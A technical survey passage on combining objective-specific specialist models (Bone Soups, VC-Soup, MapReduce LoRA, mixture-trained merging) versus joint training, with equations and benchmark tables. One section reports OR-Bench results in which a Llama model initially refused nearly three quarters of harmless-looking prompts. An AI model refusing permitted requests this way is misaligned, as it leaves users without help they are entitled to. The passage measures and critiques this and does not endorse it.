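Specialists can share information during training while remaining separate models. The developer can train each one on a blend of rewards, add some of the other objectives' data to its training data, periodically merge all the specialists and restart training from the result, or let them learn from one another's answers. Most of these methods still train only one specialist per objective, as ordinary merging does. They are meant to recover some of what merging loses without requiring a separate joint training run for every trade-off between objectives.

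### Mixed rewards

Rewarded soups averages specialists that each trained on a single reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, instead train each model on a blend that leans towards one objective. For two objectives, the blended rewards are

h₁ = b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂

h₂ = (1 − b)·r₁ + b·r₂

where b is between 0.5 and 1. Setting b to 1 gives rewarded soups again.

A user with preference weights w₁ and w₂ wants a model that is good at w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The developer rewrites this target as c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ and uses c₁ and c₂ as the merging coefficients. Matching the amount of r₁ on both sides gives w₁ = b·c₁ + (1 − b)·c₂. Since the coefficients sum to one,

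c₁ = (w₁ + b − 1) / (2b − 1),  c₂ = 1 − c₁

With b = 0.6, equal weights give equal coefficients. A weight of 0.6 on objective 1 gives c₁ = 1, which is correct because the first model trained for those weights. Above 0.6, c₂ turns negative, and the developer is extrapolating beyond both models. The coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5 for a weight of 0.7. For a weight of 1 they are 3 and −2, which triples the first model's errors and doubles the second's.

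Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy model that has two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The pure specialists end up at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their equal average is (2, 0). But r₂ is four times as steep in y as r₁, so the best compromise is (2, −0.6). Rame and colleagues showed that in this situation no single coefficient suits every parameter. With b = 0.6, the two models end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average is (2, −0.58), very close to the best compromise.

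The method pays for this at the extremes. The table shows how much weighted reward each merge loses compared with the best point for the user's weights:

| Weight on r₁ | Pure specialists | b = 0.8 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Someone who cares only about r₁ should use the pure specialist in this example. In real training, though, mixing rewards could help even at the extremes. Xie and colleagues trained T5-Large to give long answers to questions, with rewards for factuality, relevance and completeness. Models extrapolated from the mixed-reward pair outscored the pure specialists on the specialists' own objectives. When factuality was the only reward, the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply and the run had to stop early. Runs on mixed rewards were steadier and reached higher factuality,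 even though factuality had less weight in the reward. These training curves suggest that some of the gain comes from more stable reinforcement learning, so a steadier single-reward run might have closed part of the gap.

On LLaMA-2-7B, the hypervolumes were:

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | MOD | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
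| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on all three pairs, as it later did in Lee and colleagues' tests. Rewards-in-Context won on summaries, but only six of its eleven settings gave undominated models. The comparison also includes an extra step, in which Bone Soups moves the merged model 10% to 50% further from the starting model, with the amount chosen on validation data. This step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a developer could also apply it to rewarded soups.

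For the question-answering model, Xie and colleagues also trained separate joint runs. Bone Soups had much larger hypervolumes (0.86 against 0.61 for completeness and relevance), but the joint runs supplied only two or three points per front, and a front with few points covers less area. On the plotted fronts, which are a fairer guide, Bone Soups came close to the joint runs for the pair of factuality and relevance and did better on the other two pairs.

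The exact mixture seems to matter little. Xie and colleagues also tried eight arbitrary mixtures of the three rewards, and all eight beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives. To choose b, they train at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and keep the value with the highest hypervolume, which was 0.6 for all three pairs. After full training, each of the three values was best for one pair, but the differences were only 0.01 to 0.03. The merging coefficients matter more. When they used the preference weights directly instead of solving for c₁ and c₂, the result was worse than rewarded soups on the factuality and completeness pair and only slightly better on the other two pairs. Using the weights directly can only produce blends between the two mixed models, which leaves out both ends of the front.

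### Filtered and mixed data

The developer can also make specialists more compatible by changing their training data. VC-Soup, for example, keeps only preference pairs on which the rewards largely agree. For each pair, Xu and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale and measure how much higher the preferred answer scores than the rejected one on each objective. They then take the cosine similarity between this list of gaps and a list of ones. Gaps of 2 and 0.5 give a similarity of 0.86, while gaps of 2 and −1 give 0.32. With two objectives, almost every pair that passes a threshold of 0.7 has a preferred answer that scores higher on both.

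They trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO and scored 200 test prompts:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful specialist, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmless specialist, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merge of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpful specialist, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmless specialist, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge of the filtered specialists | 2.20 | 0.57 |

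Even before merging, the helpful specialist trained on filtered data beat the merge of the unfiltered specialists on both objectives, so much of the improvement came from the data. Merging also helped, since the final merged model was better on both objectives than the average of the two filtered specialists. A stricter filter moved the Pareto front outwards but also shortened it, so users had fewer extreme settings to choose from.

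In a test with honesty as a third objective, the merged model averaged 2.39 across the three rewards, compared with 1.42 for a model trained jointly with DPO on weighted losses and 0.19 for an ordinary merge. The jointly trained model scored higher than the merged model on harmlessness (0.46 compared with 0.11), so a developer who cares most about harmlessness might prefer it.

In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult examples and give every specialist some of each objective's data. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on maths and on code, then merged the two specialists in different proportions. As the code specialist's share rose, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no merged model matched both specialists. When they instead trained one specialist on 70% maths and 30% code, and the other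 on the reverse, the merged model stayed strong at both tasks over a wide range of merging proportions.

Merging specialists with different answer styles failed more strangely. One specialist learned to answer directly and the other to reason at length first, and a good hybrid would do either on request. The merged model instead gave answers of similar length whichever style was requested, and the length depended on which specialist had the larger coefficient. At one proportion, the Qwen model's answers became extremely long. Here too, 70/30 mixtures preserved the distinction between styles, on Qwen and on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

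Kim and colleagues attribute both failures to the distance between the specialists' weights. Specialists that each train on one kind of data drift so far apart that models interpolated between them perform badly, which means the specialists lack linear mode connectivity. Sharing some data keeps them closer. But a branch trained on 70% maths and 30% code has also learned both skills, so it depends less on the merge to combine them. In the test of answer styles, a single model trained on a mixture already kept the two styles apart. Merging did modestly better, giving shorter direct answers and equal or better accuracy when reasoning.

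Pure specialists also did much better in the main comparison, where Kim and colleagues merged three of them, for maths, code and following instructions. On Qwen, a TIES merge scored 83.1% on MATH-500, compared with 84.4% for the maths specialist. It scored 68.1% on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 67.5% for the code specialist. A suitable merging rule could therefore preserve both skills without sharing during training, and the steep fall in the two-specialist test is not typical of what a careful developer would get.

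### Choosing the mixtures by merging

A developer with several objectives still has to find a good data mixture for each branch, and testing every candidate with a training run would cost too much. Kim and colleagues use merged models as a cheap substitute. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly, a merge with 70% of the maths specialist and 30% of the code specialist should behave much like a model trained on a 70/30 mixture of their data. Their procedure repeats the following steps over several rounds:

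1. Train one branch per objective from the current base model. In the first round, each branch sees only its own objective's data.
2. Merge the branches with many different coefficients and score every merge on all the objectives. A statistical model of the scores so far suggests which coefficients to try next, favouring those likely to enlarge the hypervolume.
3. Make the merge with the best average score the new base model.
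4. For each objective, find the merge that scores highest on it without falling below a set level on the others. Use its coefficients to mix the branches' current data, and train that objective's branch on the result in the next round.

Suppose the best first-round merge for maths is 70% maths specialist and 30% code specialist, and the reverse holds for code. The maths branch then trains on 70% maths data and 30% code data, and the code branch trains on the reverse. If the best second-round merge for maths is 80% maths branch and 20% code branch, the maths branch's next mixture contains 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% maths data. Each new mixture is a weighted average of the old ones, so the branches' data can become more alike from round to round but not less alike.

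The procedure relies most on its approximation in the first round, when the approximation is weakest. That round merges pure specialists, and the motivating experiments show that such merges can behave very differently from models trained on mixed data. The approximation should improve in later rounds because they start from a merged model and use related mixtures, and because, on Qwen, the maximum length halves with each round.

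The method had the highest average over five benchmarks on both Qwen3-4B and OLMo. It also beat MergeMix, an earlier method that uses the same search to choose one mixture and then trains a single model on it. On MATH-500, however, the Qwen model scored 82.4%, below the TIES merge's 83.1%. The largest gains were in following instructions.

Sharing didn't increase the amount of training needed. The repeated method took 0.70 times as much training as the pure specialists on Qwen and 0.75 times as much on OLMo. MergeMix and a version that searches once and then trains new branches each took twice as much as the specialists. These figures leave out the scoring of candidate merges, which can take substantial work when each one has to answer hundreds of maths and programming questions. Kim and colleagues trained on four GPUs but ran their evaluations on sixteen.

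A developer might avoid the search by reusing mixtures from another model. When Kim and colleagues applied the Qwen3-4B recipe to the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smaller model averaged 37.5% on three benchmarks, against 34.1% for an equal merge of specialists and 33.4% for training on an equal mixture. The gain came from code and instructions, while maths was worse than with the equal merge (32% against 37%).

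All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on answers that other models had written. They don't show whether branches trained with reinforcement learning would merge equally well, and they provide little evidence about objectives that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Merging and restarting

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, keep the rewards and data separate but share parameters. They train one low-rank adapter per reward, average the adapters, add the average to the base model and repeat with new adapters. From the second round on, each specialist therefore starts with some of what the others have learned. Federated learning uses similar periodic averaging to reduce communication between machines, but in MapReduce LoRA the models being averaged are also trained on different rewards.

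The main tests used two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, and three rewards. GenEval checks whether an image shows the requested objects in the right number, colour and position; PickScore predicts which image people would prefer; and OCR measures whether requested text is legible. The joint runs used training prompts for all three rewards but scored each image only with the reward its prompt belonged to.

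| Model and method | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion**, before training | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| Best specialist for each score | 0.93 | 23.36 | 0.934 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| Joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |
| **FLUX**, before training | 0.67 | 22.01 | 0.573 |
| Best specialist for each score | 0.90 | 23.57 | 0.971 |
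| Rewarded soups | 0.77 | 22.50 | 0.868 |
| Joint training | 0.88 | 22.03 | 0.932 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.89 | 22.95 | 0.957 |

Joint training was slightly better than MapReduce LoRA on two of the three Stable Diffusion scores, but it barely improved PickScore on either generator. The PickScore gains stayed small when Chen and colleagues tried several other data mixtures, including one with four times as many PickScore batches as batches for each other reward. MapReduce LoRA also scored higher than joint training on three quality measures that neither method had trained on, for both generators, so its advantage is less likely to come only from exploiting PickScore.

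A second joint method added PickScore to the reward for the other two sets of prompts. On FLUX it did about as well as the first, but on Stable Diffusion it hardly changed the model. The results of joint training can evidently depend heavily on how the developer combines the rewards.

The comparison with rewarded soups favors MapReduce LoRA, which trained for longer. The rewarded soups rows are identical to MapReduce LoRA's results after its first merge, so MapReduce LoRA had three more rounds of training. Across all three specialists, it used about twice as many steps as rewarded soups on Stable Diffusion and 3.4 times as many on FLUX.

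A separate test on Stable Diffusion kept the total number of training steps fixed and varied how often the specialists merged. Merging ten times beat merging once at the end by 11.8% on GenEval, 1.6% on PickScore and 10.7% on OCR. Going from four merges to ten added only 1.1%, 0.6% and 0.03%, respectively. This is the best evidence that the sharing itself helps, and it suggests that a few merges provide most of the benefit.

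For video, Chen and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on visual quality and motion quality. Rewarded soups scored 4.13 on visual quality and 1.43 on motion quality. MapReduce LoRA scored 4.81 and 1.81, which also beat each specialist on its own objective (4.37 and 1.66). However, training on either objective raised both scores, and MapReduce LoRA again had more than twice the training. The comparison did not include a model trained jointly on both objectives.

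The language tests followed the Bone Soups setup on LLaMA-2-7B. After three merges, the front lay above those of rewarded soups and Bone Soups, both for summaries and for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues report gains of 43.4% in helpfulness and 136.7% in harmlessness, though these percentages, like MOD's, depend on arbitrary zero points. They took the Bone Soups curves from the earlier paper, and the front improved with every merge, so extra training probably explains part of the lead here too. On language tasks, they didn't compare the method with joint training.

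With five rewards instead of three, the method improved all five on Stable Diffusion, but it needed 1.66 times as many steps to reach similar levels.

### Does repeated merging reach the joint optimum?

Chen and colleagues argue that repeated merging converges to the best model for the average reward, while a single merge falls short. In their analysis, each specialist i starts a round at the shared parameters θ and moves to the point θᵢ that maximises

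fᵢ(θᵢ) − (1/2η)·(θᵢ − θ)²

where fᵢ is its objective and η sets how far it can move. The next shared θ is the average of these points. They claim that the process stops only where the average objective has zero gradient, provided η is small enough.

A one-parameter example shows that this isn't quite true. Take f₁ = −θ²/2 and f₂ = −2(θ − 1)². The specialists' own optima are 0 and 1, so a single merge of fully trained specialists gives 0.5. The average objective is highest at 0.8, because f₂ is four times as steep. In each round of repeated merging, the specialists move to

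θ₁ = θ/(1 + η),  θ₂ = (θ + 4η)/(1 + 4η)

With η = 0.25, the largest value the claim allows here, these become 0.8θ and 0.5θ + 0.5. Their average is 0.65θ + 0.25, which stops changing at θ = 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. More rounds won't bring it any closer to 0.8. For any η, the process settles at

θ = 4(1 + η)/(5 + 8η)

This gives 0.78 for η = 0.05 and 0.795 for η = 0.01, and it approaches 0.5 as η becomes very large.

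The gap arises because each specialist's update depends on the gradient at the point where it ends its round. The process stops when these gradients, taken at different points, cancel, whereas the joint optimum requires them to cancel at the same point. Shorter rounds keep the specialists closer together. If they merged after every small gradient step, the procedure would be ordinary joint training.

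Repeated merging is still much better than a single merge in this example. A single merge loses 0.11 of the average objective compared with the joint optimum, while repeated merging with η = 0.25 loses 0.009. Smaller steps reduce that loss further but take more rounds. The distance to the final value halves about every 1.6 rounds with η = 0.25 and about every six rounds with η = 0.05.

Another effect works in the method's favour but complicates the comparisons. After each merge, the KL penalty restarts from the merged model instead of the original one. Suppose every specialist reached its optimum and the merge combined their probabilities perfectly. One round would then multiply the current model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the average reward, and K rounds would give

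π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( K·r(x, y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/K. Real rounds stop well before the optimum, so the effect is weaker in practice. But part of the benefit of ten merges over one may come from a looser penalty, which a developer could get just by lowering β. The looser penalty also means the final model can drift much further from the original than one would expect from the stated β.

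Each merge also locks in part of the trade-off between objectives. By default, the method averages the specialists equally in every round, and a user can vary the coefficients only for the last set of adapters. On Stable Diffusion, putting all the weight on GenEval gave an OCR score of 0.66 in the first round and 0.85 in the third. Putting all the weight on PickScore gave a slightly lower PickScore in the third round (23.24) than in the first (23.36). Users get better compromises but a narrower range of them, and someone who wants only one objective may do better with an early specialist.

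### Learning from one another's experience

Reinforcement learning for robots and games has a longer tradition of training a population of policies together. MORL/D, an algorithm that Felten, Talbi and Danoy introduced in 2024, gives each policy its own preference weights and adjusts them during training so that the policies spread out along the front. The policies also store their experience in a shared replay buffer. If a policy that favours speed tries an action, a policy that favours saving energy can learn from the same record by applying its own weights to the rewards.

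In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) use this algorithm for tasks whose rewards nobody can write down. Several teachers compare short clips of behaviour, and the method fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices. Whenever these reward models change, the method recalculates the rewards for everything in the buffer so that old experience stays useful. The main tests used two scripted teachers with opposing aims, such as speed and energy efficiency in a simulated cheetah's gait.

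On the cheetah task, removing LEMUR's shared buffer hurt performance more than removing any other component tested, while leaving old rewards uncorrected caused only a modest drop. Without the buffer, each policy presumably had to learn from a fraction of the experience. LEMUR was also compared with PbMORL, an earlier method that trains a population. Its hypervolume was clearly higher on one of four tasks, a hopping robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million), and the differences on the other three were within the variation between runs. PbMORL pools the teachers' comparisons into one reward model, so testing LEMUR against it doesn't isolate the effect of shared experience.

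This approach can't be applied directly to language models. The control policies use an algorithm that can learn from actions they didn't choose, while common methods for language models, such as GRPO, assume that the model being trained wrote the answers it learns from. One can correct for this by multiplying each answer's influence by the probability that the model being trained gives it, divided by the probability given by the model that wrote it. But the updates become noisy when the two models differ. Suppose the model being trained gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the model that wrote them gives them 10% and 90%. The first answer then gets a weight of 9 but appears in only a tenth of the samples, so a few rare answers dominate the update.

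Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, tested how much two models should share. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on the same maths problems at the same time and compared three arrangements with separate GRPO runs:

- When each model trained on all of the other's answers as well as its own, average accuracy fell. The stronger model benefited at times, but the weaker one struggled with answers it would seldom have written.
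- When the models shared only their rewards, each model judged its own answers against the results of both. Accuracy was at or above that of separate training for most of the run.
- When a model failed every attempt at a problem that the other had solved, it received one of the correct answers and trained to make that answer more likely. This gave the best average accuracy, and the extra computation was less than 1% of the cost of generating one round of answers.

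Both models had the same objective here, and the successful rule may not carry over to objectives that conflict. In the earlier example with three answers, the helpful specialist almost always writes the helpful but harmful answer a. Because that answer gets the maximum score from the specialist's own reward, the specialist never "fails" and would never receive the careful answer c. A rule for conflicting objectives would have to pass on answers that do well on the combined reward, even when the learner's answers already score well on its own reward. Under a weak penalty, the specialists hardly ever write compromise answers and lack reliable probabilities for them, which the shared answers could provide. DPO, which trains on fixed pairs, could use the shared answers without any correction.

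### Training a set to cover the front

The models in a population can also share a goal. HaM, a 2024 method, trains a set of policies to maximise the hypervolume they cover together, so what each model should learn depends on what the others already do.

Suppose specialist A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, specialist B scores the reverse, and the reference point is (0, 0). If A becomes slightly more helpful, the covered area grows by 0.2 times the improvement. If it becomes slightly more harmless, the area grows by 0.7 times the improvement. A therefore trains as if harmlessness had 78% of the weight. Adding a balanced model C, which scores 0.6 on both, lowers the 0.7 to 0.3 because C already covers some of that area, and the effective weight on harmlessness falls to 60%. An exact copy of A adds no area, so training to increase the area encourages the models to spread out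 without anyone assigning them weights.

This goal also rewards models that lie in a dent in the front, as D does when C doesn't exist. But the reference point now affects what the models learn as well as how they rank. With the reference point at (0.3, 0.3), A and B cover no area, so a small improvement in either brings no reward.

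## Which approach wins when both are tested on the same task?

Two studies reach different answers. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang et al.) finds that merging specialist models balances helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness better than training one model on mixed data. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) finds that training one model jointly on maths, coding and three other skills works about as well as combining five specialists, and uses far less computing.

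### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues sorted ten preference datasets into five groups according to what the annotators had judged. They then used DPO to train a specialist on each group, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Two groups each covered two qualities (helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness), so the specialists trained on them had learned a compromise before any merging.

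For joint training, they tried fixing the data proportions by hand, selecting examples with a reward model, and limiting how much the datasets conflicted. The third method, called Hummer, did best of the three on both base models. For merging, they tried twelve existing rules and their own singular-vector method, RESM. RESM gives a specialist more weight in layers where that specialist has many unusually large changes, and keeps more patterns in some layers than in others.

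Their headline figure averages the percentage improvements over the starting model in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness score is the average of two tests. Salad-Bench measures how often the model responds safely to dangerous prompts, and OR-Bench measures how often it answers prompts that only look dangerous. The last column shows the headline figure recalculated with Salad-Bench as the only test of harmlessness.

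| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Average gain | Gain without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama**, at the start | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Best data mixture | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.16% | 2.4% |
| Rewarded soups | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.60% | 3.1% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 14.97% | 2.9% |
| **Mistral**, at the start | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – | – |
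| Best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.53% | 2.2% |
| Rewarded soups | 42.2 | 60.7 | 81.4 | 72.5 | −0.16% | 1.0% |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.36% | 3.4% |

On Llama, more than three quarters of RESM's gain comes from harmlessness, and all of that comes from OR-Bench, where the merged model refused fewer harmless prompts. This improvement is useful, but most people would call it helpfulness rather than harmlessness. The original model refused nearly three quarters of these prompts, so there was a lot of room to improve, and the low starting score makes the gain look larger as a percentage. On dangerous prompts, the merged model became slightly less safe, with its Salad-Bench score falling from 91.16 to 89.92, while the models trained on the three data mixtures all became slightly safer.

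Another of their results shows how misleading this average can be. Training the Llama model on three of the groups one after another made it slightly less helpful, less honest and less safe, but raised its OR-Bench score from 27 to 72, for an average gain of 12.2%. That was a larger average gain than the best data mixture achieved, even though the mixture improved every score.

Without OR-Bench, the three methods in the table are within a percentage point of one another on Llama, and rewarded soups comes first. The published averages for the Llama mixture are also higher than those calculated from its individual test scores. Recalculating gives a gain of 8.8% instead of 10.16%, which puts the mixture behind rewarded soups.

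The results for Mistral are better evidence for merging, although the figures are smaller. On Mistral, RESM beat the best mixture on helpfulness and both harmlessness tests, and trailed it by only half a point on honesty. But the honesty test has 500 prompts, so its standard error is about 2.2 points. An error of that size would move the average gain by 1.2 percentage points, out of RESM's total lead of 1.8.

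Testing thirteen merging rules and only three mixtures also gave merging more chances to produce a high score. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the best of thirteen would score about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the best of three, on average. On each base model, nine of the twelve existing rules had a lower published gain than the best mixture. One TIES variant gained 11.1% on Llama but only 0.7% on Mistral, so a developer who chose it for its Llama result would have gained little on Mistral. RESM's result is less likely to be luck, because it came first on both models, with ordinary singular-vector merging second.

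The specialists also had more tuning. Yang and colleagues varied the DPO penalty and the learning rate, with eight possible combinations, and kept the best specialist for each group. For the hand-set mixture, they describe trying three proportions but no similar search over training settings.

### Maths, coding and three other skills

*To Mix or To Merge* starts from Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 14 million examples, then used GRPO with rewards that a program can check to train five specialists and one joint model. The specialists, for maths, coding, science, instruction following and agentic tool use, trained for 400 steps each. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps on all the prompts mixed together. Each prompt had a reward rule for its own domain, so no two rewards competed over the same answer.

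They combined the specialists in eight ways, including on-policy distillation. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Average score | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0 | – |
| The matching specialist on each benchmark | 60.2 | 15,779 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 53.7 | 15,779 |
| TIES merge | 61.0 | 15,779 |
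| On-policy distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |
| Joint training | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Specialists trained for 200 steps, then merged | 57.0 | about 7,900 |

Joint training, distillation and the TIES merge all did slightly better than using the right specialist for each benchmark. The 0.4-point gap between distillation and joint training is too small to matter, and the researchers chose distillation from the eight methods based on its score on these same benchmarks. Every method of combining the specialists except the plain average scored between 60.2 and 61.6.

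The plain average is the same as rewarded soups with equal weights. It shrinks each specialist's changes to a fifth of their size, which loses much of what the specialists learned. If this had been the only merging method tested, joint training would have won by more than seven points and the study's conclusion would have been very different.

The joint run used 58.3% as many GPU-hours as training the specialists and distilling them. It used 64% as many as training the specialists and combining them with a TIES merge, which needs no distillation.

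The researchers also compared the two approaches at what they call a similar budget, with five specialists trained for 200 steps each and one joint run of 1,000 steps. Joint training scored 4.15 points higher. Although the total number of steps was equal, the specialists would have used about 2,200 fewer GPU-hours than the joint run, based on the average GPU-hours per step in the full runs. With those extra hours, each specialist could have trained for about 255 steps. If the merged score rises in a straight line from 57.0 at 200 steps to 61.0 at 400, it would be about 58 at 255 steps, and joint training would still lead by about three points.

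### What the skills gain from one another

Training on one skill often improved others. Maths training raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.7% to 58.5%, while science training raised it only to 53.8%. Training on instruction following raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 56.0% to 67.8%.

The joint model scored 60.7% on the tool-use benchmark, compared with 59.1% for the tool-use specialist. If the joint run drew prompts in proportion to the size of each dataset, it saw fewer than a third as many tool-use prompts as the specialist did. The other four specialists, which trained on other skills, stayed within a point of the original score. Together, these results suggest that the other skills help with tool use once the model has some practice with tools.

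Other evidence of mutual benefit is weaker. On the 2025 AIME, the joint model scored 73.4% and the maths specialist 70.4%. Of the 30 problems, the joint model did better on 12, worse on 9 and the same on 9. Without three of those problems, it would have scored lower than the specialist. The benefit can also be one-sided. A model made by merging the coding and maths specialists scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.7% for the maths specialist, but 60.4% on one programming benchmark, compared with 65.0% for the coding specialist.

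The two approaches also led to gains on somewhat different problems. Most of the problems that the TIES-merged model newly solved were ones that a specialist had also learned to solve. In most domains, the joint and distilled models' newly solved problems overlapped less with those of the specialists.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar tie on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. The share of tasks completed did not differ significantly between merged specialists and a jointly trained model, or between simple and more elaborate merging rules. The differences were only one or two tasks, which could be due to chance.

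### Joint training and self-checking

The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* got worse at judging its own attempts at problems, an ability the nine benchmarks don't test. The researchers asked each model to judge its attempts once from the final answer alone and once from the reasoning alone, then compared its verdicts with the correct answers.

| Model | Judging the answer | Judging the reasoning |
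|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Merged specialists | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Joint training | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The tool-use specialist scored highest at judging reasoning (91.1), perhaps because it had to keep checking what its tools returned. The joint model also trained on tool use but did not keep this ability.

Part of the joint model's low score comes from an odd test. For instruction following, the model had to judge from the reasoning, without seeing the answer, whether the answer met requirements such as a word limit. The joint model scored 27.5 on this test and the merged model 79.1. Without it, the joint model averages 68.3 and the merged model 83.4, which still leaves a gap of 15 points. The researchers also counted any verdict they could not extract as negative, so a model that had stopped writing verdicts in the required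 format would score badly even if its judgement was sound.

The researchers recommend training models separately and then merging them when a developer wants a model to catch mistakes in its own reasoning, or when good specialist models already exist. They recommend joint training when computing is scarce.

### Separate output layers for separate objectives

Whether joint training beats merging can depend on the form it takes. Shen, Xia and colleagues compared several forms in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*. Their method, multi-action-head DPO (MAH-DPO), uses one shared network with a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Each head converts the network's internal state into logits for the next token.

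During training, each head learns only from preference pairs for its own objective, such as helpfulness or honesty, while the shared network learns from all the pairs. To generate each token, the model takes a weighted average of the heads' logits, much as MOD does with separate specialists. Because the heads share the rest of the network, the developer runs one network instead of several. With two heads, responses took 13% longer and needed 7% more memory than with one.

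The main comparison on conflicting values used Llama-3.1-8B and about 167,000 preference pairs. Pooled DPO trained one head on all the pairs. MODPO, an earlier extension of DPO, also uses one head but gives the objectives fixed weights. A second test used 7,500 pairs in which helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers. The scores came from trained reward models. Methods that used weights gave the objectives equal weight.

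| Method | Helpful | Honest | Truthful | Helpful, conflicting pairs | Honest, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Merged DPO specialists | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MAH-DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 0.612 | 0.353 |
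| PPO on the average reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | – | – |

In the first test, merging beat pooled DPO but lost to MODPO and MAH-DPO, so whether merging looks better than joint training depends on which joint training method it is compared with. Joint training can also make some objectives worse while improving another. PPO produced the most helpful model, but honesty and truthfulness fell below their starting levels.

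In the second test, the advantage of MAH-DPO over merging shrank to less than the variation between runs. Pooled DPO collapsed. Shen and colleagues attribute this to contradictory signals passing through a single head, but that may not be the whole explanation. If the same two answers appear in both orders, the sum of the two DPO losses is lowest when the model leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so such contradictions should keep the model near its starting point rather than make it much worse. However, DPO controls only the relative probability of the two answers, so both can become less likely while other, worse answers gain probability.

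Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve maths problems accurately and explain them engagingly. Accuracy was about 73% for every DPO method, but a language-model judge rated 87% of MAH-DPO's answers engaging, compared with 74% for the merged specialists. Even the accuracy head alone produced engaging answers 87% of the time, so most of the improvement must come from the shared network rather than the separate heads.

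The judge came from the same model family as the model that labelled the training pairs for engagement. On 100 problems, the judge's ratings rose from 46% for the starting model to 85% for MAH-DPO, while the majority rating from three people rose from 64% to 87%. The improvement is real, but it was smaller in the human ratings. Neither the people nor a second judge, GPT-4o, rated the merged specialists, so the size of MAH-DPO's lead over merging remains uncertain.

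### Why the results disagree

**The measure of success** is the easiest explanation to test, because the comparison can be recalculated from the published scores. Dropping OR-Bench removes nearly all the difference between mixing and merging on Llama, but RESM keeps its lead on Mistral, so the measure can't explain everything.

The training budget clearly matters in *To Mix or To Merge*, where halving the specialists' training turned a tie into a 4.15-point lead for joint training. The budget explains less of the result on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, because each specialist made one pass over its own group of datasets. The five final runs together covered all the data once, much like a single run on the full mixture.

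**Tuning** is harder to assess from published results, which rarely include the settings that researchers tried and rejected. An experiment on a different problem shows how much one overlooked setting can matter. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play several roles in a team, using either one shared adapter or a separate adapter for each role. In an arrangement where three copies of a model solve a maths problem and a fourth settles on an answer, separate adapters reached 50.9% accuracy and the shared adapter 46.5%.

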